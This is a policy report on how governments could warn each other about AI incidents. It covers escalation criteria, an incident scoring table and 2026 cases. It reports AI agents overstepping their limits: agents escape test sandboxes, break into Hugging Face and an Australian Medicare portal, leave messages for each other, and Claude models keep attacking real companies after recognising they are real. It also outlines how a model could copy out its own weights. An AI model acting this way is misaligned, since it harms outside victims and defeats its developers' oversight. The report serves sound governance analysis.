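Gomez and colleagues combined the different kinds of trigger into one procedure and tried it on real cases, which they say nobody had done before for AI. They started from 27 considerations found in AI laws, incident databases and the rules of other fields. They kept those that recur across fields, bear on the decision and are practical to judge with limited information. Eight criteria remained, and an official would take them in this order:

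1. Causation: was AI a cause of the event?
2. Scope: does an existing legal exclusion, such as one for military systems, apply?
3. Immediate escalation: did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did a model's weights leak, or did the developer lose control? Any of these is enough, even if no harm has followed.
4. Pattern: does the event share a root cause with earlier ones within a set period? If so, the official judges them as a group.
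5. Harm: has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and is it at level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Spread across borders: does containing the event require international coordination?
7. Irreversible harm: does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Near miss: did a narrowly averted event reveal a failure that could affect other systems or countries?

The answers lead to one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means governments need to coordinate, and applies when an incident meets any of the conditions for immediate escalation or causes severe harm that spreads across borders. "Alert" means governments should share information or offer help, for instance after a revealing near miss. "Discard" means no international response is needed.

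Gomez and colleagues left intent out of the criteria because officials can seldom establish it in the first assessment, and because health authorities must report an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. Leaving it out is especially useful for relations between states, because an official can apply the test and send a warning before anyone has settled who was to blame.

For the trial, Gomez and colleagues applied the steps to ten incidents on paper. They asked whether the procedure would have led to escalation, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They then varied the facts to see when the answer changed.

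| Incident | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-espionage | Hackers linked to China used Anthropic's coding tool against critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Deepfakes | Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without consent, about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate |
| Exposed database | Researchers got into the database of Moltbook, an AI agent platform, and found 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
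| Psychological harm | About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
| Hostile agent | A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Ricin plot | Indian authorities broke up an alleged poison plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed | Discard |
| Military targeting | The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
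| Missed warning | OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities to a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Influence campaigns | Russian military intelligence funded fake news made with generative AI | Escalate |
| Poisoned training data | A Russian-linked network of more than 280 websites fed disinformation into AI training data | Escalate |

The procedure worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI had a clear part, but was harder to apply to harm that builds up slowly. In the deepfake and psychological cases, the official could reach "escalate" only by grouping many small events under the pattern criterion. The scoring of these cases is also hard to follow. Gomez and colleagues report that the grouped harm was severe enough to escalate, but also that neither case reached level 4 in any single category when they applied the scale's own numbers, so another assessor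 could reasonably have stopped at "alert".

The hostile agent raises a similar doubt. Gomez and colleagues classified it as loss of control, but it led only to an alert, even though loss of developer control is supposed to trigger immediate escalation. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it, so perhaps nobody could say whose control it had escaped. The operator and model would also be unknown in the first hours of many other intrusions.

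### Four faults in existing rules

Gomez and colleagues used the trial to identify four faults in the reporting criteria of current rules, including SB 53 and the EU AI Act.

Waiting for confirmed harm is the fault that matters most for a channel between states. A company may discover that someone has stolen its model's weights but be unable to see what the thief does with them. Gomez and colleagues would allow an alert before any harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. They slightly misdescribe California's law on this point. The definition they quote also counts property damage from stolen weights, but it comes from the law's section on whistleblowers. The duty to report stolen weights applies only if death or bodily injury results, so it is even narrower than they suggest.

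Another fault is judging each event alone. A single deepfake might score 2 or 3 for severity, but millions of them together do far more damage than that score reflects. SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no rule for adding incidents together.

Some thresholds are also impossible to apply in practice. To decide whether an AI system has infringed EU laws on fundamental rights, a developer would have to list all the relevant obligations and then work out what a breach of each would look like in its own data. California's numerical thresholds are easy to apply but exclude a wide range of smaller incidents. Gomez and colleagues prefer DORA's approach, which uses several moderate thresholds: more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, at least two EU countries involved, or a cost above €100,000.

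The last fault concerns continuous harm, such as the effect of chatbots on vulnerable users. If such harm were enough to trigger an alert, the alert would never end. Gomez and colleagues suggest measuring the normal rate and reporting only unusual rises, as banks do with fraud. This would require years of data that only the developers have. Karson and Koh would leave slow problems out, which seems more practical for a crisis channel, at least at first.

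Better wording would not fix all of this. Gomez and colleagues argue that a trigger needs agreed definitions, and that definitions are useless unless someone has the data to apply them. For example, intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaigns, and pooling all the AI companies' data would not have revealed them.

These results come from a desk exercise in which the same people designed the procedure, chose the cases, scored them and decided which answers were correct. The exercise covered only ten cases, and two of them overlap because the influence campaigns and the poisoned training data share an entry in the AI Incident Database. None of the ten involves an agent breaking into foreign computers on its own. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge the cases differently, and they recommend exercises with outside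 participants. The trial is good evidence that existing rules have gaps, but it provides much less evidence about whether officials in Washington and Beijing, working separately and under pressure, would reach the same answer.

### Nine hours without hospital records

A hypothetical case shows how much the tests differ. An AI agent that an American company is testing escapes its test environment and gets into a foreign hospital's network, where it disables the patient records. Staff work on paper for nine hours until they restore the records from a backup. The outage affects 12,000 of the hospital's 40,000 patients and costs $2 million. Thirty patients go home a day late because their test results were unavailable, but nobody dies or is injured.

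The table applies each test as if the two governments had adopted it for their channel, whether or not the law it comes from would cover this company or this hospital.

| Test | Does it catch the case? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Perset and Aranda: AI incident | Yes | The agent disrupted critical infrastructure |
| Perset and Aranda: serious AI incident | Probably not | The hospital recovered its records, so the disruption was reversible |
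| Perset and Aranda: serious AI hazard | Yes | Patients could plausibly have died |
| State of California: critical safety incident | No | There were no injuries, and the damage was one five-hundredth of $1 billion |
| European Commission: serious incident | Arguably | The longer hospital stays might count as serious harm to health |
| Zhang and colleagues: catastrophe | No | The harm was far below dozens of casualties or billions of dollars |
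| Karson and Koh: AI incident | Probably, during the outage | Lives were in danger, but the response might not have been "large-scale" |
| Gomez and colleagues: escalation | Yes, escalate | The developer lost control of the agent |

Small changes in the facts can greatly change how the case is classified. If a nurse cannot see an allergy warning and gives a patient a wrong dose that injures them, the case becomes reportable in California, because a loss of control has caused bodily injury. If the backup fails and the records are permanently lost, the case probably becomes a serious incident for both the OECD and the EU.

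Suppose instead that the agent never escaped and a criminal told it to attack the hospital. Under the eight-step test, the condition for immediate escalation would no longer apply. The harm is probably below level 4, since the exposed database, with its 1.5 million access tokens, scored only 2 or 3. The outcome would therefore drop to "alert", even though the hospital was affected for the same nine hours.

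The outage would meet some of DORA's thresholds, which apply only to financial firms, and miss others. It affected 30% of patients, well over the 10% threshold, and cost more than €100,000, but it lasted less than 24 hours and involved one country.

The answers also depend on when a government applies the test. In the first hour, nobody knows whether the backup will work, whether patients will die, or whether the agent has reached other hospitals. At that point, the EU's allowance for uncertainty would justify an initial report, and the incident would probably meet Karson and Koh's definition. By the tenth hour, the hospital is running normally and the case looks minor. A government that waits for the full facts may therefore decide not to send a warning that would have been useful nine hours earlier.

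### Where to set the bar

A low threshold produces too many alerts. The European Commission limits its reporting duty to serious incidents partly to avoid reports that need no action from the authorities. The problem is worse between rivals, because an official who receives many trivial alerts may stop reading them carefully or start to wonder whether the other side is hiding something important among them.

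To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose that AI agents cause 1,000 cross-border intrusions in a year, and that a foreign government might mistake five of them for attacks.

- If every intrusion makes an alert due, the official on duty receives almost three a day, and one in 200 matters.
- If alerts are due only when a developer has lost control of an agent and it has entered a hospital, a power grid or a government network, there might be 40 a year, including four of the five that matter. One alert in ten is then important, which is enough to keep people reading, but the system misses one dangerous case.
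- If the threshold is 50 deaths, most years would have no alerts at all.

The third option is close to useless for preventing a crisis, though it looks safe. Once 50 of its citizens have died, a government will know without a hotline and will already be looking for someone to blame. A message from the country where the agent came from may then sound like an excuse. A late report is still useful to a regulator, whose job is partly to prevent the next accident. So a threshold that works well enough in California could be much too high for a channel between Washington and Beijing.

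A very high threshold would also leave the channel idle. Karson and Koh want the two sides to exchange routine messages so that the people at each end stay in practice, and catastrophes are too rare to provide that practice.

States could avoid choosing a single threshold by attaching different duties to different levels of incident. The Future Society recommends mandatory reports for severe incidents and voluntary ones for near misses, though it was writing about companies and their regulators. The eight-step test has a similar split between "escalate" and "alert". In the hospital case, the company's loss of control could justify an immediate call, while a harmless escape from the same test environment could go into a written message that someone reads the next morning. However, officials may put embarrassing cases in the slower category.

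For the upper level, a short list of event types seems better than a minimum number of deaths. The list should include only events where the sending government knows something the victim does not, such as that an agent escaped and nobody ordered it to attack. Harm could still raise a message's priority without being a condition for sending it.

Even that would leave out how an event looks to the affected government, which is important to states and isn't part of any of these tests. An agent that slips into a military command network, reads a few files and breaks nothing has done less harm than the one in the hospital, but it is much more likely to be mistaken for preparation for war. An official using the eight-step test could even discard the event because of the test's exclusion for military systems. A trigger for the American and Chinese channel could address this by requiring an alert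 whenever the other side might reasonably take the event for an attack.

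## Autonomous cyber activity: telling an accident from an attack

In 2026, agents built by American companies broke into an AI platform, an Australian government website and the systems of several other organisations. Nobody had told them to attack any of these victims.

### Who decided on the break-in

An AI agent can end up in someone else's network in four main ways.

| | Who wanted a break-in | Who chose this victim | Example |
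|---|---|---|---|
| State attack | A government | The government's hackers | The espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025 |
| Crime | A criminal | The criminal | A gang that uses an agent to rob a bank |
| Runaway test | A company, but only on a practice target | The agent | OpenAI's agents in Hugging Face's systems |
| Self-chosen intrusion | Nobody | The agent, to finish an ordinary task | An OpenAI agent in an Australian health portal |

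Autonomous cyber activity includes tests that get out of control and intrusions that an AI agent initiates on its own. State attacks and crimes usually don't count, even if an agent carries out most of the operation, because a person picked the target.

The victim may see the same traces in all four cases. Suppose a ministry's security staff find that someone used a stolen password at night, copied some files and sent them to a public website. They may notice that the intruder worked too fast to be human, but they can't see the instructions the agent was following, which are on the computers of whoever ran it. Signs that usually point to a professional intruder can also mislead them. Spies send their traffic through other people's servers to hide where they are, and OpenAI's agents did much the same in July because their test environment blocked the direct route.

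AI systems can also choose to intrude on other systems outside a laboratory. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that had altered a gym's booking system. The user had only wanted to book a class, but the assistant reserved classes earlier than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list.

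### Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have had no route to the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got out of the sandbox on 8 July. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its systems. They ran commands on 41 of its server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI describes these actions as an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test.

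Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) says that an autonomous AI agent system carried out the whole attack and that the company did not know which model the system used. To analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, investigators first tried commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The investigators then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Their analysis showed what the intruder had done, but not who had sent it.

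The investigators also said they had separated real damage from "decoy activity", as they would with an intruder who meant to mislead them. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, later joked, without naming a country, that the company had suspected a frontier lab because the agent was so sophisticated. Open Forum's *Running amok*, an Australian commentary, adds that the suspected lab was "presumably Chinese".

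On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an internal alarm led OpenAI to investigate its agents. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. By comparing their evidence, the two companies took a day to settle a question that Hugging Face had been unable to answer alone.

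OpenAI (2026) disclosed the case on 21 July. Delangue said Hugging Face strongly believed there was no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed its agents' activity only after someone had notified the FBI.

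OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, the company took a compromised server offline, but resumed its hacking tests two days later. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier.

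The break-in stayed a matter between companies partly because both are based in the United States. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, imagines the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model and concludes that "this would be an international crisis." That may be too confident, since governments tolerate much foreign hacking. But American officials would have found it hard to treat the company as purely private, because Chinese law obliges companies to assist the intelligence services. Chinese officials could have similar doubts about OpenAI, which has done work for the Pentagon.

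One clue suggested that the intruder was not an ordinary spy. According to Schneier, the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to concern hacking tests. A spy with that much access would probably have looked at more. But the clue was much more useful to someone who already knew that AI companies run such tests and that an agent might cheat on one.

### An Australian health portal, June to September 2026

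The Australian case began with a research task rather than a hacking test. Someone at OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

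The Australian government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct most of these dates:

- 19 June: the agent breaks into the portal.
- 24 July: the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) publishes a notice about the Hugging Face case, apparently unaware that an OpenAI agent has already been inside an Australian government system.
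- By 12 August: OpenAI's security team has recorded the break-in, which it found while reviewing billions of old test and training runs.
- 10 September, 2.42 a.m.: OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public.
- 11 September: staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: the agency confirms that the weakness OpenAI described is real.
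- 19 September: the news reaches the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.
- 23 September: Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach in New York.

The victim received a message after 83 days, and the message took nine more days to reach the people who would handle a crisis. OpenAI was responsible for most of the first delay but not for the second. Its email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox that Services Australia checked once a day, so the agency handled it as a technical fault to verify. Nobody had arranged for such a message to go straight to senior officials.

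OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Kwon said OpenAI had learned to tell victims early, even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

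Australia is a US ally, and nothing suggests that Albanese suspected Washington. He directed his anger at OpenAI. The Tribune's *In world’s 1st, AI agent hacks Australian health portal* reports that he called the breach unacceptable and that his government expressed its "extreme concern" directly to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. He also complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

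A less friendly government could have read the same events differently. Suppose the portal had belonged to China's health ministry, and its staff had found the intrusion on their own in late August. They would have traced it to an American company that had known about the break-in for at least two weeks without telling them. A later explanation from the company or Washington would have looked like a cover story.

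### Break-ins that the victims missed

The Hugging Face disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude, its AI model, entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth. All four happened in exercises where Claude had to break into a practice machine and find hidden text. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

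- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, and it carried on after recognising that the company was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company.
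- An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, identified the first three cases by the next day and contacted the victims on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

Anthropic took much longer to work out why its models did this. In July, it said the incidents were closer to operational failures, because Claude had apparently believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. In September, after reading the models' written reasoning more closely and rerunning parts of the incidents, it concluded that the models had acted recklessly and discounted evidence that their targets were real. Even a developer with complete records can be wrong about the cause at first. But Anthropic could tell almost at once that nobody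 had ordered the attacks, which is what a worried government would most want to know.

The Tribune reports that Google and Meta have also disclosed cases. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. OpenAI says it has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended.

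Victims and the public didn't always hear from the developer first. OpenAI's agents also took over a German wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI acknowledged this only after Reuters had reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It also said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

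The table compares the cases with the fullest public timelines.

| Case | Break-in | Developer discovered it | Developer told the victim | Delay | Victim noticed first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 9 days | Yes |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 83 days | No |
| Anthropic's first three cases | April or later | 24 July | From 27 July | Three to four months for the earliest | No, for the two it reached first |
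| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | August or September | At least six months | Not public |

No government is publicly known to have warned another in any of these cases. The developers contacted the victims directly. That worked well enough for private companies, which mainly needed to know what to repair, but badly in Australia, where the government also had to decide how to interpret the intrusion.

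The list probably leaves out many intrusions. Developers found most of these cases by searching old records after Hugging Face had caught one, and a developer that doesn't search its records will have nothing to report. The cases are therefore better evidence that victims miss such intrusions than of how often intrusions happen.

### An attack that somebody ordered

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude to spy on companies and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers chose about thirty targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November.

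In a victim's logs, much of this would have looked like the accidents of 2026, because an AI agent was rapidly trying one way in after another. Anthropic could tell more because it could see the accounts, the instructions and when people stepped in. If the hackers had run a model on their own computers, no company would have had those records.

The instructions can also be misleading. The hackers had told Claude they worked for a legitimate security firm and were doing defensive testing. So a developer that finds "this is a test" in its records can't be sure that it was one. It would also need to know who ran the agent and whether the test appears in its own plans. Another government would then have to decide whether to believe the answer.

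People still use AI for deliberate attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cyber operations and other misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. So a government that finds an AI agent in its networks has good reason to suspect an attack, though it now has good reason to consider an accident too.

### When a state answers for a company's agent

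The victim's government will also want to know whether it can hold another state responsible. Under international law it can do so only if the conduct counts as that state's own and breaks one of its obligations. The usual rules on whose conduct counts come from articles that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001:

- A state answers for its own organs, such as its army or a ministry, even when they exceed their instructions.
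- It answers for private people and companies that act on its instructions or under its direction or control.
- It answers for private conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

State control is hard to prove. In 1986, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua. But it did not hold the United States responsible for the rebels' abuses, because that would have required proof that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they were committed.

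Under these rules, the United States is not responsible for what OpenAI's agents did in Hugging Face or the Medicare portal. OpenAI ran them for its own purposes, and no published evidence suggests that an official directed them. The United States would be responsible if the Pentagon had hired the company to break into a particular foreign network, or if a military unit had launched the agent, even if the agent then strayed beyond its target. A state that says "we did not order that" therefore has a good legal defence if a company ran the agent, but a poor one if its own military did.

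The UK AI Security Institute is a harder case because it is part of the British government. If a model got into a foreign ministry during one of the institute's hacking tests, Britain could not say that a private company had done it. In July 2026, while testing how well Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could hack, the institute recorded 19 actions in which the models tried to compromise real people and organisations, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

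Even then, Britain might not have broken any rule. An accidental intrusion that damages nothing is not a use of force. It is also hard to call unlawful intervention, which requires coercion. The remaining claim is that the intrusion violated the other state's sovereignty. France holds that a state's cyberattack on French systems can violate French sovereignty, while Britain doubts that there is a separate rule on sovereignty for cyberspace.

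The company may still face legal action. Australia has been considering whether the Medicare breach broke Australian law, and Schneier asks why American prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He compares the Hugging Face break-in to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that got out of its creator's control. But a prosecution would come months or years later, too late to help a government decide how to respond on the night of the incident.

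### What a duty of due diligence would add

Under the principle of due diligence, a state can also be responsible for what it failed to do about other people's conduct. The classic case fits AI incidents well. In 1946, two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships.

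A similar duty would apply once a government knew that an AI agent on its territory was breaking into foreign systems. The government would have to take reasonable steps to stop the agent and, on the Albanian precedent, warn the states in danger. The victim would not have to prove that anyone ordered the intrusion. This is a big advantage for a warning system, because the duty would begin while attribution was still uncertain.

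States disagree about whether such a duty binds them in cyberspace. Germany and Japan say it does, while the United States has said it sees too little state practice to support a general obligation. In 2015, experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States and China, agreed only on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. A private company's accident arguably isn't an internationally wrongful act, so even the voluntary norm may not cover it.

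The duty also depends on what the government knows. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, but the United States would have had no duty to warn Australia unless American officials had been told about the breach or should have known about it. A government could therefore avoid the duty by asking its companies few questions. That excuse has been weaker since July, because every government now knows that hacking tests can escape their sandboxes. Australia could reasonably argue that a state where companies run such tests ought to require them to report escapes. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they had discretion over whether to notify, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

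Minor cases might also fall outside the duty. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential study of the law on cyber operations, limits the duty to operations with serious adverse consequences for another state. An agent reading some file names on a statistics server would probably not meet that threshold, although a government might badly want an explanation.

### Human control of cyberattacks

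In September 2026, shortly before the Washington summit, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed limits on what AI systems may do in cyber operations. Both took part in a long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University. A Reuters report in the Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, summarises their ideas.

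Sisson argues that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications systems, or on its strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants explicit red lines against AI systems that decide on their own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wants to protect infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare, and suggests a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

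The limits make the most sense for operations that governments plan. They would stop an army from letting an agent decide when to attack a rival's early-warning network. Sisson also cites the risk of a malfunction.

But a rule about who may start an attack does little to prevent an accident. Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a test and gets into a Chinese network that carries nuclear communications. No human started the attack, so it breaks the rule, even though nobody decided to break it. OpenAI did not intend for its agents to get into Hugging Face either. To prevent this, the two governments would have to turn the principle into duties for the companies that test hacking agents.

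Sisson's rule could make an accident look worse. If Beijing believed that Washington kept humans in charge of every such attack, it might conclude that a human had ordered this one. But both governments would already have called such an attack unacceptable, so the American side would have a strong reason to explain itself quickly.

Jiang's protected sectors could also serve as a list of places where an intrusion should always lead to a call. The list would need to be drawn up carefully, because Hugging Face isn't in any of the three sectors he names, while the Medicare portal is part of healthcare but held only statistics, as far as anyone has found.

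Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries don't use the same words for very different degrees of autonomy. The Hugging Face case shows how much their interpretations could differ. People at OpenAI started the tests, and in June the staff on duty looked into an alarm and let the agents continue. One government could call that human control, because a person could have stopped the agents and chose not to. Another could say that nobody was in control, because nobody understood what the agents were doing.

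Automatic defences raise the same problem. Jiang describes a case in which a defensive AI responds to suspicious activity on its own, and the other side takes the response for an attack and retaliates. The defender would say that its system had only reacted. Under Sisson's rule, the two governments would have to agree beforehand whether software that disables a foreign server in self-defence counts as starting an attack.

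## Model leakage: what it is and how it would be reported

OpenAI could end the Hugging Face break-in by stopping its agents, but it could not have stopped agents that a thief was running on stolen copies of its models.

People use "stolen" and "leaked" for at least seven different events. Five of these are model leakage, because the owner loses exclusive control of the weights. The other two, unauthorised use and distillation, are not leakage, because the weights stay where they are. In unauthorised use, an outsider gets access to a model on its owner's servers. In distillation, someone trains a new model on another model's answers.

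| Event | What gets out | Can the owner recall it? | Does another state need to know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by a state | The weights | No | Third countries might, but the thief already knows |
| Theft by criminals | The weights | No, though police may seize some copies | Yes, if the model is dangerous |
| An insider's leak | The weights, to one buyer or to everyone | No | Yes, if the model is dangerous and the buyer isn't that state |
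| Accidental publication | The weights, to anyone who downloads them in time | Only if nobody has downloaded them | Yes, if strangers have a dangerous model |
| A model copying itself out | A copy that nobody controls | Only by finding every copy | Yes, at once |
| Unauthorised use | The model's answers | The owner can cut off access | Only if someone uses the access for an attack |
| Distillation | The model's answers, as training material | No, but the owner can block further questions | Not urgently |

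### Thefts and leaks so far

No theft of a frontier model's weights is publicly known as of 5 December 2026. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because a spy who copies a file leaves the original in place and has good reason to keep quiet. Several victims of the 2026 break-ins noticed nothing until a developer told them.

The leading companies also appear to be exposed. RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights sets out five levels of security. Level three should keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees, while levels four and five are meant to resist the best state hackers. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at level three or slightly below. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), which summarises the article, reports Anthropic's response that countering advanced state-backed threats would take more investment.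 Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that Reuters could not independently verify the assessments.

Stealing weights means moving very large files. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte, and copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours. A company can watch for a transfer of that size, but it can interrupt the theft only before the copying finishes.

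The well-known older leaks involved models that were not the most capable of their day:

- In October 2022, intruders took image-generating models from NovelAI, a small American company, and the files spread online.
- In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the models kept circulating.
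- In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of a customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an older model.

None of these leaks is known to have led to an attack on another country, but they show that an owner can do little once the files are on the internet.

An insider may also be working for someone else. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and software while secretly working with Chinese companies. Those files weren't model weights, but a company that caught an employee copying weights would also have to ask who was going to receive them.

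The closest case in 2026 involved Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 business customers and suffered two break-ins in October. On 9 October, Fireworks said it had seen no sign that model data had leaked (杨, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, 2026). A month later, it said that "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" belonging to a small number of customers had been affected (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026).

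Half-trained models belonging to ordinary businesses are no threat to another state. But a government that had passed on the reassuring finding of 9 October would have had to correct it a month later. The customers also depended on their supplier for the news. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that one of them, Notion, heard about the incident on 2 November and learned four days later that the intruders might have reached customer data. Frontier developers also rent computers from cloud companies, so someone outside the developer may be the first to notice a theft.

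### Stolen access

Criminals often steal access to a model instead of the model itself. At least 14 AI platforms reported security incidents between October and early November 2026, according to a count by the security firm Wiz cited in Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Hackers were often looking for access keys, the codes that let software use a model at a customer's expense.

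In one case that Wiz traced, someone tested a stolen key within 30 minutes and then made between 14 and 120 calls a day, apparently to check that it still worked. On the fourth day, the traffic rose to about 800,000 calls in 30 hours, and it stopped when the company that owned the key fixed the problem. Greig reports that some victims of such attacks had run up charges of $1 million before anyone cut off the access.

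A foreign government doesn't need a warning when someone uses a stolen access key only to run up a customer's bill. It might need one if hackers used the key to attack its power grid, but the warning would then be about the attack. The developer would still control the model and could usually look up what the hackers had asked it to do.

### A model that copies itself out

The Hugging Face break-in is the closest public case to a model getting out by itself. But nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the models copied their own weights elsewhere. They sent commands to outside systems while running on computers that OpenAI could turn off.

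A model that really copied itself out would have to reach its own weights, move perhaps a terabyte without setting off an alarm, and rent or hack into computers with enough specialised chips to run it. If it succeeded once, it could do it again from the new location.

Other states need to hear about this case fastest, because the copies may be running on rented servers in their territory and only those states can order the servers shut down. It may also be the easiest to report, because although the developer would be embarrassed, nobody would have to accuse a foreign government.

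### Weights that anyone can download

Many companies publish their models' weights, including most of the leading Chinese developers. Moonshot AI says its Kimi K3 trails the best American models but matches or beats them on some tasks, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anyone can download the model, run it without Moonshot's knowledge and remove its safeguards.

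Publishing a model is not a leak, because the company gives up exclusive control on purpose. Yet a criminal who downloads a published model is in much the same position as one who stole it, since in both cases the developer can't get the files back or see what happens to them. Whether a model leaked is therefore a poor measure of danger. A leak is worth reporting because other governments don't know about it, whereas everyone can see that Moonshot has published a model.

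A theft matters to other states only if the stolen model can do something dangerous that published models can't. Similarly, a company that signs the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models need not apply the code's security measures to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. A warning about a theft would go out of date once another company published an equally capable model, because the stolen copy would then add little to the danger.

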